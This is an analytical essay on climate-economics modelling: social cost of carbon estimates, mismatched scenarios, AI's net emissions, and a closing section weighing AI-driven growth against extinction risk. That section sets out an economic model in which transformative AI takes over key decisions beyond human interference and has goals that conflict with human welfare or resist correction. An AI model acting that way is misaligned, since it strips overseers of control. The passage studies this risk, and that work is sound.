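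The EPA followed a similar design in 2023. It ran one set of projections, one climate model and one discounting method with three alternative damage modules, including the one from GIVE. The three results could therefore differ only because of the damage modules, whereas the gap between $30 and $6 in 2010 could have come from almost any part of the models. The EPA's central estimate was $190 a tonne, with $120 at a discount rate of 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent.

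Most of the gap between these figures and the $53 in DICE comes from discounting. Barrage and Nordhaus found that the EPA's draft estimates were very close to their own at the same discount rate, and DICE gives $170 at 2 per cent. This agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic but is weaker evidence about damage, because the damage modules draw on overlapping research.

### Official use in 2026

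US agencies began using such estimates in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), and mostly stopped in 2025, after President Trump disbanded the working group. In May, Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the White House's reviewing office, told agencies that the government no longer had a uniform estimate. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), he limited agencies to the minimum analysis of greenhouse gases that their statutes require, and told those that must count tonnes not to give them a dollar value. The guidance revoked the EPA's $190 estimate (Chemnick 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*).

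Clark's main reason is uncertainty. The guidance lists eight sources, including future growth, population, technology and the right discount rate, and Clark argues that a very uncertain dollar figure would mislead people when compared with more certain costs. Pindyck had complained about several of the same inputs but concluded that a rough price was better than none. The model results support Pindyck here. Changing the discount rate in DICE moves the estimate between $33 and $429. That range is wide, but all of it is above zero, the price implied by leaving carbon out.

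When the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026, it estimated that the repeal would increase emissions but gave the increase no dollar value. It put the gain to households and businesses at up to $1 trillion over 25 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) warns that this analysis is hard to compare directly with the EPA's 2024 analysis of the same limits because the two used different methods.

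Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* recalculated the repeal's effect for cars and other light vehicles and found a net cost of at least $700 billion up to 2050. It added the climate damage and replaced the EPA's assumption that only the first two and a half years of fuel savings benefit drivers. Its model also combines households' decisions about whether to keep, sell or scrap old vehicles and how far to drive them, which the official 2018 models handled separately. The EPA had argued that the repeal's effect on global temperature was too small to distinguish from the uncertainty. Resources for the Future replies that many small effects add up, and that good practice is to include each one with its uncertainty.

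### Warming from one future and incomes from another

Many studies of climate impacts have combined the warming of one future with the economy of another. Around 2010, climate scientists chose four greenhouse gas paths, called Representative Concentration Pathways, so they could start their simulations while other researchers worked out matching social and economic futures. The highest, RCP8.5, became a common stand-in for a world without climate policy. The matching futures, called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, came later. Only one of the five, a rich world growing quickly on fossil fuels, produced emissions as high as RCP8.5.

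A study that combines RCP8.5 with slower growth, or with today's incomes, includes the warming caused by rapid growth but not all the income that growth would bring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heat kills 300 × T / y people per million each year, where T is warming and y is income as a multiple of today's. Deaths fall as income rises because richer people can afford cooling. The table compares two consistent worlds with a mixture of them, using DICE's formula for the loss of income.

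| | Warming | Income (multiple of today's) | Heat deaths per million a year | Income lost per person (share of today's income) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast fossil-fuelled growth** | 4.5°C | 10 | 135 | 70% |
| **Moderate growth** | 3°C | 3 | 300 | 9% |
| **Warming of the first world, incomes of the second** | 4.5°C | 3 | 450 | 21% |

The mixture has more heat deaths than either consistent world, but its money loss is less than a third of that in the fast-growing one. A mismatched pathway can therefore exaggerate harm when income protects people from it, or understate harm when income gives them more to lose. The mixture also includes the warming from fast growth but leaves out most of the growth itself, which would be the main benefit in any account of fossil fuel use.

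Climate researchers have responded in several ways. For the simulations behind the IPCC's 2021 report, they paired each emissions path with a compatible social and economic one and named the pair after both, as in SSP5-8.5. Researchers increasingly report impacts at a given level of warming, such as 2 or 3°C, so that others can combine them with a plausible economy for the year that warming is reached. The National Academies asked for emissions projections that depend on the population and income in each scenario, so that emissions from one scenario are never combined with the economy of another.

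Researchers have also questioned RCP8.5, the highest emissions path. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* in 2020 that scientists should stop presenting it as business as usual, because it would need about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. In 2021 the IPCC judged such high emissions unlikely. Defenders answered that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 closely, and that lower emissions could also cause high warming if the climate proved very sensitive. Those are good reasons to keep simulating a very hot world, but they don't justify combining that much warming with an economy that could not have caused it.

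### Mistakes that all parts of a model share

DICE cannot contradict itself about economic growth, but it can be wrong about growth in every equation at once. Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of its output projections "a complete disaster". In the 1992 version, world output grew 2.6 times between 2015 and 2100, and in the 2023 version it grows 6.5 times. (Comparing growth instead of levels largely removes the effect of a change in how the model converts currencies.)

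The 1992 model projected 399 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air for 2015, close to the current version's 402, so checking it against the climate record would have revealed little error. But it also projected a poorer future, with less output for warming to damage. That is one reason why rerunning it gives a social cost of carbon of only $18 a tonne, against $61 now. Changes in the discount rate and the damage estimates also explain some of the increase.

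Separate models can at least expose an error by disagreeing. In 2010 the gap between FUND's $6 and PAGE's $30 showed officials that something needed explaining. An error in the common distribution for climate sensitivity would not have shown up this way, because it would have affected all three models. Harmonising inputs therefore removes false disagreements but makes shared mistakes harder to notice.

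At least two more shared assumptions of this kind in DICE push the results in opposite directions. The model assumes that every country joins in climate policy at the same carbon price, which makes abatement look cheaper than it will be. It also assumes that technology improves at a fixed pace whatever governments do, although Barrage and Nordhaus call the evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulation "overwhelming". That probably makes abatement look too expensive, since a carbon tax would encourage companies to develop cheaper alternatives to fossil fuels. To find out which error is larger, modellers have to compare the model's assumed costs with what countries actually pay to cut emissions, because running the model again cannot show this.

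## Does AI cut emissions or add to them?

Researchers who model AI's climate benefits and harms separately have reached the opposite conclusion from those who model them together. Two estimates from 2025 put the emissions that AI could prevent in 2035 at several times those of all the world's data centres. But in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to the DICE model and found that it would raise emissions and warming by 2100 unless climate policy becomes much stricter.

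### The IEA's estimate

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, published the first of the 2025 estimates. In its Widespread Adoption Case, *AI and climate change* puts the saving from wide use of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings at 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. For example, such tools can save around 10 per cent of the energy that heats, cools and ventilates a large building, or 5 to 10 per cent of a vehicle's fuel through better routes and driving. Data centres now emit about 180 million tonnes a year through the electricity they use, or 0.5 per cent of emissions from burning fuel. The saving would be four times their emissions in 2035 in the IEA's Base Case and three times in its Lift-Off Case, in which AI grows faster. Those ratios imply data-centre emissions of about 350 and 470 million tonnes.

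The two sides assume different levels of use. The saving is a technical potential, while the Base Case is a projection of what will probably happen. The IEA itself warned that there was "currently no momentum" to ensure widespread adoption and that the total effect could be marginal even in 2035. If use of the tools reaches a share a of the widespread case, and savings grow in proportion, the net saving in millions of tonnes is

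N = 1,400a − 350

AI then breaks even at 25 per cent of the potential in the Base Case, and at about a third in the Lift-Off Case. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* found that uptake in the energy sector was still slow. Companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier, and policies promoting such uses of AI covered less than half of the world's energy demand.

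The data-centre figures overstate what AI adds to emissions because they cover every kind of computing, including video streaming and file storage that people would use anyway.

The 2025 comparison also leaves out economic growth. The IEA has since estimated that if AI makes the economy grow faster, this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, depending on how widely people use AI. It expects existing AI tools to save over 13 exajoules, about 3 per cent of final energy consumption, if companies overcome the barriers. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), an IEA presentation, lists the savings, the growth effect and data-centre demand side by side for 2035 but does not combine them.

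If the percentages refer to the same total, faster growth adds roughly 4 to 17 exajoules to energy use. Data centres will use about 3.4 exajoules by 2030 on the IEA's central projection. Together these come to between 8 and 21 exajoules, against savings of 13. Whether AI saves energy overall therefore depends on the growth effect, which rises as AI use increases. The full saving assumes that factories and drivers adopt AI everywhere, so it fits poorly with the low growth effect, which assumes that AI spreads slowly.

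Emissions, however, do not depend only on energy use. The IEA expects AI to add to economic growth mainly in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where output can rise without much more energy. It also finds that energy policy and technology affect energy demand far more than AI's boost to growth does.

### Stern and colleagues' estimate

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in three sectors alone, compared with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes from data centres. Stern is the economist whose high estimate of the social cost of carbon Pindyck contrasted with Nordhaus's. Several co-authors work at Systemiq, a consultancy.

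Their method starts from the S-curve, the usual path of a new technology, which spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. They rated each low-carbon product from dark red to dark green on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a maturity score, which determines the product's market share on the sector's S-curve. They then judged how AI would change the ratings by 2035. For example, if AI finds a protein that makes a meat substitute taste better, the substitute's attractiveness rating goes up and its market share rises along the curve. In power and road transport, they also estimated how much more efficiently people would use existing equipment with AI.

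| | What AI changes | Saving in 2035 (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Power** | Solar and wind plants deliver up to 20% more of their capacity | 1.8 |
| **Meat and dairy** | Alternative proteins take 18–50% of the market instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| **Cars and other light vehicles** | More shared trips, cheaper electric cars, better-placed chargers | 0.5–0.6 |
| **Total** | | 3.2–5.4 |

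The range of the total comes almost entirely from food and is not a margin of error. The highest food figure applies only if alternative proteins cost no more than meat and dairy in every product category, in which case more than half of AI's climate benefit would depend on what people eat. The power figure has no low case, although it is based on an improvement of "up to" 20 per cent.

All the savings are relative to a business-as-usual scenario in which governments keep their announced climate pledges, which are more demanding than current policy. This baseline leaves less coal and gas power for AI to displace, but it also includes solar and wind farms that countries may not build. If they don't, there will be fewer farms whose output AI can increase.

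For data centres, Stern and colleagues used three scenarios of AI's roll-out (limited, base and accelerated) and multiplied the electricity use in each by the emissions per unit of electricity in three IEA scenarios for the world's grids. They extended the growth rate forecast for 2022 to 2030 through 2035. They also held constant, from 2022 to 2035, the emission factors behind the grid figures and the load factors of power plants, which are the share of maximum output that plants actually deliver. The benefit estimate includes AI raising the load factors of solar and wind farms by up to a fifth, but the harm estimate leaves this improvement out of the grid that supplies data centres. This mismatch slightly overstates data centres' emissions, so correcting it would strengthen the conclusion.

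The conclusion also holds if the scenarios are mixed, because even the smallest saving minus the largest footprint leaves a net cut of 1.6 billion tonnes. But lower uptake than assumed could reverse it. To break even, AI must achieve half of the smallest saving under the accelerated roll-out and an eighth under the limited one.

Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects, such as extra trips when shared rides become cheap, and any use of AI that helps polluting industries. They acknowledge these omissions, explaining that they wanted to establish the size of the potential savings. They are less careful when they add that counting "positive" rebound effects, such as spare energy that could power carbon capture, would probably make the savings much larger. Including only the favourable rebounds would bias the result.

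The estimate by Stern and colleagues is at least twice the IEA's, but the two hardly contradict each other. The IEA counts existing tools in industry, buildings and transport. Stern's team counts power, food and cars, and relies partly on new proteins and batteries that AI has yet to find. The estimates overlap mostly in transport, so someone who believed both could add much of one to the other.

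### Which kind of AI saves carbon

Joshi (2026), an energy analyst, raises a different objection in *The AI Climate Hoax*, which collects 154 claims of climate benefits from eight sources, including the IEA's and Stern's work and publications by Google and Microsoft. Only 26 per cent cited published academic papers, 29 per cent cited corporate publications and 36 per cent cited nothing. Of the claims, 97 per cent concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as software that forecasts wind or recognises objects in satellite images. Only four, all from one Microsoft document, concerned general-purpose generative tools such as ChatGPT. Yet generative AI accounts for most of the expected growth in energy use. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

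If that is right, a net figure for "AI" subtracts the footprint of one product from the savings of another. This is legitimate for estimating the effect of all AI together, but it misleads a government deciding whether to approve a data centre for chatbots. Heating controls and wind forecasts would save the same energy without the data centre, so their savings belong in the baseline.

Joshi also found a baseline error, or at least a figure that could lead readers to make one. Google reported that a mapping tool for rooftop solar panels would help its partners cut emissions by about 6 million tonnes, roughly 6,000 times the emissions from running the tool in 2024. But that figure counts all the emissions the panels will save over their lifetimes, including panels that people would have installed anyway. If the tool were responsible for one installation in a hundred, it would save 60,000 tonnes,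 or 60 times its 2024 emissions. The tool is therefore probably still worthwhile, but by a far smaller margin.

The audit supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It shows that many corporate claims are poorly supported, but not that AI's potential savings are small. It counts claims rather than tonnes, so a claim about a billion tonnes has the same weight as one about a single factory. Joshi classed narrow-purpose generative tools as traditional, including a chatbot trained only on climate reports, along with 17 claims whose type was unclear. The 97 per cent figure therefore means that few claims concern mass-market chatbots, not that older methods produce nearly all the savings. Joshi did not examine the models behind the gigatonne estimates, and a claim without a citation may still be true.

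Two campaign groups, Beyond Fossil Fuels and Climate Action Against Disinformation, commissioned the research, according to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*. Google replied that it bases its estimates on scientific methods and transparent principles. Microsoft declined to comment, and the IEA did not respond. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who was not involved in the research, agreed that people in the debate often lump very different technologies together.

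### How much data centres emit

The harm side is easier to measure than the benefit side, but estimates still differ by a factor of more than ten. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed inventory so far, with records of 9,946 data centres. Xie and colleagues used signs such as liquid cooling and very dense server racks to identify the data centres meant for AI. They then estimated each site's electricity use and multiplied it by the emissions rate of the local grid, or of the site's own generators where it has them.

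| | What the estimate covers | Emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| **Xie and colleagues** | Electricity for AI data centres | 20 in 2024, 48–69 in 2030 |
| **IEA** | Electricity for all data centres | 180 in 2024, about 350 in 2035 |
| **Stern and colleagues** | Electricity for all data centres | 400–1,600 in 2035 |
| **Ye and colleagues** | All data centres, including manufacture and construction | 220 in 2020 |

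Most of the gap comes from differences in scope and date. According to Joshi, the IEA attributes only about 15 per cent of data centres' present electricity demand to AI, and 15 per cent of 180 million tonnes is 27 million, close to the inventory's figure. Stern and colleagues chose their roll-out scenarios before the IEA published its own. The IEA's two cases fall between their limited and base ones, so their top figure is well above what the IEA now expects. In 2026 the IEA judged very fast growth before 2030 less likely, because chips, turbines and grid connections are scarce, but thought faster growth was possible after that.

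The inventory probably misses some AI computing, since Xie and colleagues left out sites without enough public evidence. It also counts some non-AI computing at mixed-use sites, and leaves out emissions from making the chips and constructing the buildings.

The inventory puts this footprint in 2030 at 69 million tonnes under current policies and 48 million if grids are on course for net zero by 2050, both more than twice the 2024 level. On-site power is a large part of why policy doesn't reduce it further. Because a grid connection can take years, American developers are installing their own gas generators, which on present plans will supply a fifth of the electricity for the country's AI data centres by 2030. In Texas, cleaner grid power alone would cut the data centres' 2030 emissions from about 17 to 10 million tonnes, but gas generators raise them back to 16 million. Stern and colleagues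 leave this out because they assume that data centres draw average grid power.

### AI inside DICE

Ye and colleagues put benefits and harms into one model. They split DICE's economy into an AI sector, with its own capital and workers, and a sector for everything else. More AI output lets machines do more of the work and makes productivity grow faster, with diminishing returns to productivity growth because new ideas become harder to find.

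AI then affects emissions in three ways. Computing emits carbon directly, through electricity use and the making of the equipment. Applications of AI cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy. Growth raises emissions because a larger economy uses more machines and energy. In simplified form, emissions before any climate policy are

E = (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

K is ordinary capital and K_AI is the AI sector's capital. σ and σ_AI are the emissions per dollar of each, and Ω is the share of emissions that AI's applications remove. Ω grows with AI output but cannot exceed 10 per cent. Ye and colleagues set its growth so that applications save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, which is between the estimates of the IEA and of Stern and colleagues. They thus accept large savings and even assume that these cost nothing.

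One modelled scenario resembles the spread of computers and the internet (information and communications technology, or ICT), and the other resembles an industrial revolution. The table gives the effects under a weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne and rises by 2.5 per cent a year, and then how the loss changes under stricter policies. The savings from applications are differences between the published totals.

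| | ICT-like AI | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth in income per person in 2100 (1.8% without AI)** | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| **Emissions in 2100: added by growth (billion tonnes)** | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| **Added by computing** | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| **Removed by applications** | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| **Net addition (to 61.8 without AI)** | 14.4 | 49.3 |
| **Extra warming by 2100** | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
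| **Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs: weak policy** | 21% | 27% |
| **Optimal carbon tax** | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| **Warming held to 2°C** | 10.6% | 3.0% |

Ye and colleagues measure gains and losses as permanent changes in consumption. ICT-like AI brings a gain of 7.6 per cent, and climate losses under weak policy reduce that by 1.6 points. In the other scenario, the gain is 87 per cent and the climate loss is 23 points. AI is therefore still a net benefit in both scenarios, even with weak policy.

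Strict climate policy also makes AI a better investment, even though AI pollutes. Warming reduces the output that future AI could produce, and strict policy limits warming. Under weak policy, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 3.3 per cent in the ICT-like prospect and 5.1 per cent in the other. Holding warming to 2°C raises these shares to 3.7 and 12.7 per cent.

### Testing the DICE result

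The estimate of computing emissions starts from a mismatched ratio. To get σ_AI, Ye and colleagues divided the 2020 emissions of all data centres, 220 million tonnes, by $0.95 trillion of AI capital, a figure taken from a record of corporate investment in AI. The inventory puts AI data centres at only 20 million tonnes in 2024, but leaves out manufacture and construction, which account for about two thirds of the energy according to Ye and colleagues. Tripling the figure to include them gives 61 million tonnes, so the starting ratio looks more than three times too high, even before allowing for AI's growth between 2020 and 2024. Ye and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations to test uncertainty, but varied only how fast this ratio falls, not its starting value.

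The high starting point matters more as AI capital grows. In the ICT-like prospect, computing emits 9.9 billion tonnes in 2100, 55 times what all data centres emit today. In the other prospect, it emits 40.4 billion tonnes, more than the world now emits from burning fuel. The model assumes that after 2050 the carbon intensity of AI capital falls no faster than that of everything else. That is pessimistic for a sector that runs on electricity, which can be decarbonised sooner than steelmaking or aviation.

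Other assumptions favour AI, including that its applications cut emissions at no cost and that it reduces climate damage through better forecasts and warnings. Ye and colleagues assume that AI could eventually lower the damage caused by 3°C of warming from 3.1 to 1.8 per cent of output, with half of this effect arriving by 2050. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports such estimates. Without this adaptation, the climate costs of ICT-like AI under weak policy rise from 21 to 36 per cent of its gains.

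The shares of a fifth and a quarter also seem to include damage that AI does not cause. Ye and colleagues measure the loss against an ideal world in which AI delivers its gains while temperatures follow a path from the original DICE. They use the same ideal world for all three climate policies, and from their description its temperatures seem to be those of DICE's best policy, which reaches 2.6°C this century. If so, the loss reported under weak policy covers the whole rise from 2.6 to 3.5°C, although DICE reaches 3.4°C without AI and AI adds only the last 0.1°C. By DICE's damage formula, that 0.1°C costs 0.24 per cent of output in 2100, far below the permanent loss of 1.6 per cent.

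Part of that difference comes from the long horizon. Under weak policy, warming continues after 2100 and peaks at 6.4°C with ICT-like AI and 5.4°C without it. Both temperatures are far above the 1 to 4°C range for which Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the damage formula, so the result is fragile. With two other damage functions from the literature, climate costs offset 5 per cent or 106 per cent of the gains from ICT-like AI under weak policy. In the second case AI leaves people worse off, although the optimal carbon tax reduces the share to 8 per cent.

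### Savings that come later

The two estimates for 2035 compare emissions and savings in a single year. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, object that this ignores when emissions and savings happen. Data centres emit now, while the savings need years of testing, financing and construction, so AI builds up a "carbon debt" in the meantime. Even if later savings offset every tonne, bringing net emissions over the whole period to zero, the extra warming will already have done harm by melting ice and burning forests.

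The argument is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on uptake. Suppose data-centre emissions rise steadily from 180 million tonnes in 2024 to 350 million in 2035, and AI's savings rise steadily from nothing to the IEA's full 1,400 million. Over those eleven years data centres emit 3.0 billion tonnes and AI saves 8.4 billion, so there is hardly any debt. If uptake reaches only a tenth of the potential, AI saves 0.84 billion tonnes, and the debt in 2035 is over 2 billion tonnes and still growing.

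Sterman and Turliuk also added AI to En-ROADS, a public online climate simulator. According to MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), AI's own emissions add about 0.1°C by 2100. Making AI four times as energy-efficient barely changes this, partly because people use AI more when it is cheaper. Economic growth is the larger danger, because warming in 2100 goes from 3.3 to 3.6°C if AI eventually raises world output by 25 per cent.

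The 0.1°C in En-ROADS and the 0.1°C in DICE measure different things. The first covers only AI's own emissions, while the second is the net effect of computing, growth and savings in the ICT-like prospect. The estimates of the growth effect are closer. Ye and colleagues' ICT-like AI raises income per person by about 14 per cent by 2100, compared with 25 per cent in En-ROADS, and the resulting temperature change is a few tenths of a degree or less in both models.

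### Why the answers differ

Economic growth accounts for most of the disagreement. The formula above gives a rough estimate of its share when applied to the ICT-like prospect, with computing emissions lowered to match the inventory. The estimate ignores the smaller effects that changing one part of the model has on the others.

| Change in emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Computing emissions as published | Computing emissions scaled to the inventory |
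|---|---|---|
| **With the growth effect** | +14.4 | +8.0 |
| **Without the growth effect** | +2.9 | −3.6 |

Without growth, and with a better starting figure for computing, AI cuts emissions in DICE too, in line with the findings of the IEA and of Stern and colleagues. With growth, AI adds to emissions whichever computing figure is used. The mismatched ratio therefore affects the size of the result more than its sign. The ratio matters more in the industrial-revolution prospect, where computing makes up two thirds of the gross addition. Correcting it there would roughly halve the net increase, to 23 billion tonnes.

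A study of whether AI tools save more carbon than they use can reasonably leave out growth. But using its result while also counting AI's growth as a benefit creates a mismatch. The IMF avoided this mismatch by using a single model.

The size of the growth effect is disputed. In the ICT-like prospect, 14 per cent higher income comes with about 21 per cent more emissions from growth, because the model ties emissions to capital and AI makes production more capital-intensive. The IEA expects energy demand to rise less than output because the gains go mainly to services. The IEA's view is probably the better guide to the next decade, when AI will mostly do office work. If AI later runs factories and robots, the DICE version may be closer.

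Differences in date and policy explain much of the remaining gap between the estimates. The IEA and Stern and colleagues look at 2035, when AI applications also save 3 billion tonnes a year in DICE with AI. The large additions to emissions come decades later, under a carbon price that stays low. The two estimates for 2035 also compare potential savings, rather than projected ones, with projected footprints, so poor uptake could turn their net savings into net increases.

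If governments hold warming to 2°C, AI can hardly change total emissions, since any extra tonne in one place requires a cut elsewhere. Instead, it changes the carbon price needed to meet the limit. In DICE, that price is $222 a tonne in 2050 without AI. It is almost the same, $226, if AI's effect is like that of ICT, but rises to $677 if AI is like an industrial revolution, in a world that is also far richer and better able to pay.

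## AI growth forecasts set against catastrophe risk

Many forecasters expect faster economic growth to be AI's main benefit, and some think its worst possible harm is human extinction. People often weigh the two informally by comparing a growth figure from one study with an extinction probability from a survey. These figures often describe different kinds of AI over different periods, so the resulting estimate combines inconsistent assumptions.

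### Growth from one future and risk from another

Published growth figures differ enormously. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder Open Philanthropy considered whether advanced AI could make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year. Acemoglu studied tools that help people with some of their current tasks, while Davidson studied AI that could replace most workers, including researchers.

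Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put such forecasts on a tree of possible futures. Transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It then takes over the most important decisions, beyond human power to interfere, with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they go wrong later and resist correction with probability p₄. The chance of catastrophe, which here means extinction or permanent loss of human control, is

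P = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Growiec and Prettner assign Acemoglu's growth estimate to the scenario in which transformative AI never arrives and AI poses no extinction risk. Growth reaches 30 per cent only after an AI takeover, because slow human decisions hold the economy back until then. Comparing Acemoglu's figure with a survey's estimate of extinction risk therefore combines the growth from one scenario with the risk from another, and makes AI look worse than it is in either.

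Comparing 30 per cent growth with the risk from the same survey makes AI look too safe, because survey figures usually cover the total chance of extinction by some date, including futures in which transformative AI never arrives. Superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. They gave that figure in a 2022 tournament that ran for four months with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Growiec and Prettner reproduce it with illustrative inputs of their own, setting p₁ at 20 per cent and the other three probabilities at 10 per cent. These inputs give a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe after a takeover. That is the figure to compare with the growth that follows a takeover, and it is fifty times the survey figure.

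The periods also differ, with Acemoglu's estimate covering ten years and extinction forecasts usually running to 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of near or total extinction by then at 5 per cent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. If the AI risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, only 0.4 per cent falls in the next ten. Timing matters even when both estimates cover the whole century. At a 2 per cent discount rate, and with equal welfare every year, a 3 per cent risk reduces expected future welfare by 3 per cent if it comes immediately, 1.6 per cent if it is spread evenly, and 0.7 per cent if it comes in 2100.

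Older forecasts are another problem, because many AI forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have proved too low. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was almost exactly right, at 40 per cent against an actual 40.7, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low.

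Faster AI progress than expected is a reason to doubt a growth estimate based on what AI could do in 2024, but it also affects the catastrophe risk. In the superforecaster illustration, raising the chance of transformative AI from 20 to 100 per cent, with nothing else changed, raises the risk from 0.38 to 1.9 per cent. An analyst who updates only the growth estimate would be combining it with a risk estimate that assumes slower progress.

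### Jones's cutoff

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts growth and extinction into one calculation. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the observation that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are probably also the most dangerous. Extinction also ends the growth, so the benefit exists only if people survive. Let U₀ be total welfare without AI, U₁ total welfare with AI if humanity survives, and δ the chance that AI kills everyone at once. With the welfare of the dead set at zero, AI is worth having if

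(1 − δ) × U₁ > U₀

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

The answer depends mostly on how much extra welfare people get from extra wealth. In the standard formula Jones uses, this depends on risk aversion, γ, which is the same quantity as η in the Ramsey rule. Another constant sets how good it is to be alive at all. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, because Americans' choices about safety imply that they value a year of life at about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year.

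With γ equal to 2, the yearly welfare of someone who consumes c times today's average is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year without AI and 10 per cent with it, and uses a combined rate of 2 per cent a year for discounting, births and deaths. Average discounted welfare is then 6.5 without AI and 6.83 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9 per cent. If AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, the average would be 7 and the highest acceptable risk would still be only 7.1 per cent.

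| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 1 or less, welfare has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any extinction risk short of certainty. Jones finds that result unappealing, and most estimates from people's actual choices put γ above 1.

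Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do as people get richer, and because extinction also takes away years of life. The last column assumes that AI also halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With γ at 2, this raises the acceptable risk six-fold, while going from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption does not even double it.

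The effect of a lower discount rate also depends on whether people live longer. Jones lowers the discount rate until it is close to zero in the world where AI extends life. With infinite consumption but unchanged death rates, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Much of that increase comes from population growth, which is permanently faster because deaths fall while births stay the same. In a simpler version with fixed births and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

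Jones also considers AI that carries the same risk in every year of use. Society should keep using it as long as the yearly risk times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is less than the growth rate. With growth at 10 per cent, an average American should accept a risk of up to 1.7 per cent a year. At γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption should accept up to 4 per cent, and someone with twice the average only up to 0.8 per cent, so a single cutoff for the whole world hides a conflict between rich and poor.

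### Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner use nearly the same method as Jones but conclude that far less risk is acceptable. In their baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and growth is 1.75 per cent a year without transformative AI and 30 per cent with it. They find that a planner acting for humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. With γ at 2, the limit is about 0.001 per cent, thousands of times lower than Jones's.

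Most of the gap comes from the value each model places on being alive. Jones fits this value to people's choices, whereas Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero for someone living at subsistence. Their published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. If today's consumption is an American's yearly spending, subsistence is about a dollar a year. People so far above subsistence would gain almost nothing from growth compared with what they would lose by dying. In the baseline, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones. Using six instead, with every other number unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

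The finding that AI should be almost perfectly safe before deployment therefore depends heavily on an implausible calibration. Their other main conclusion, that society spends far too little on AI safety, is much more robust. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still 80 per cent. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because with the economy growing by 30 per cent a year, the remaining consumption would catch up with that of a world without AI in about seven years.

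The discount rate affects the result in different ways depending on when the extinction happens and how fast extra wealth loses value.

| Discount rate | Acceptable immediate risk, γ = 1 | Acceptable immediate risk, γ = 1.5 | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2%** | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| **1%** | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| **3%** | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |

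The last column assumes that AI will certainly end humanity, but only after a period of rapid growth. A more patient planner accepts this only if extinction comes later. When the risk is immediate, a more patient planner accepts more of it if γ is 1, because faster growth keeps adding welfare forever. If γ is 1.5, a more patient planner accepts less, because welfare has a ceiling that ordinary growth will also approach in time. AI then only brings the same welfare sooner, which matters less to a patient planner, while extinction still eliminates all future welfare.

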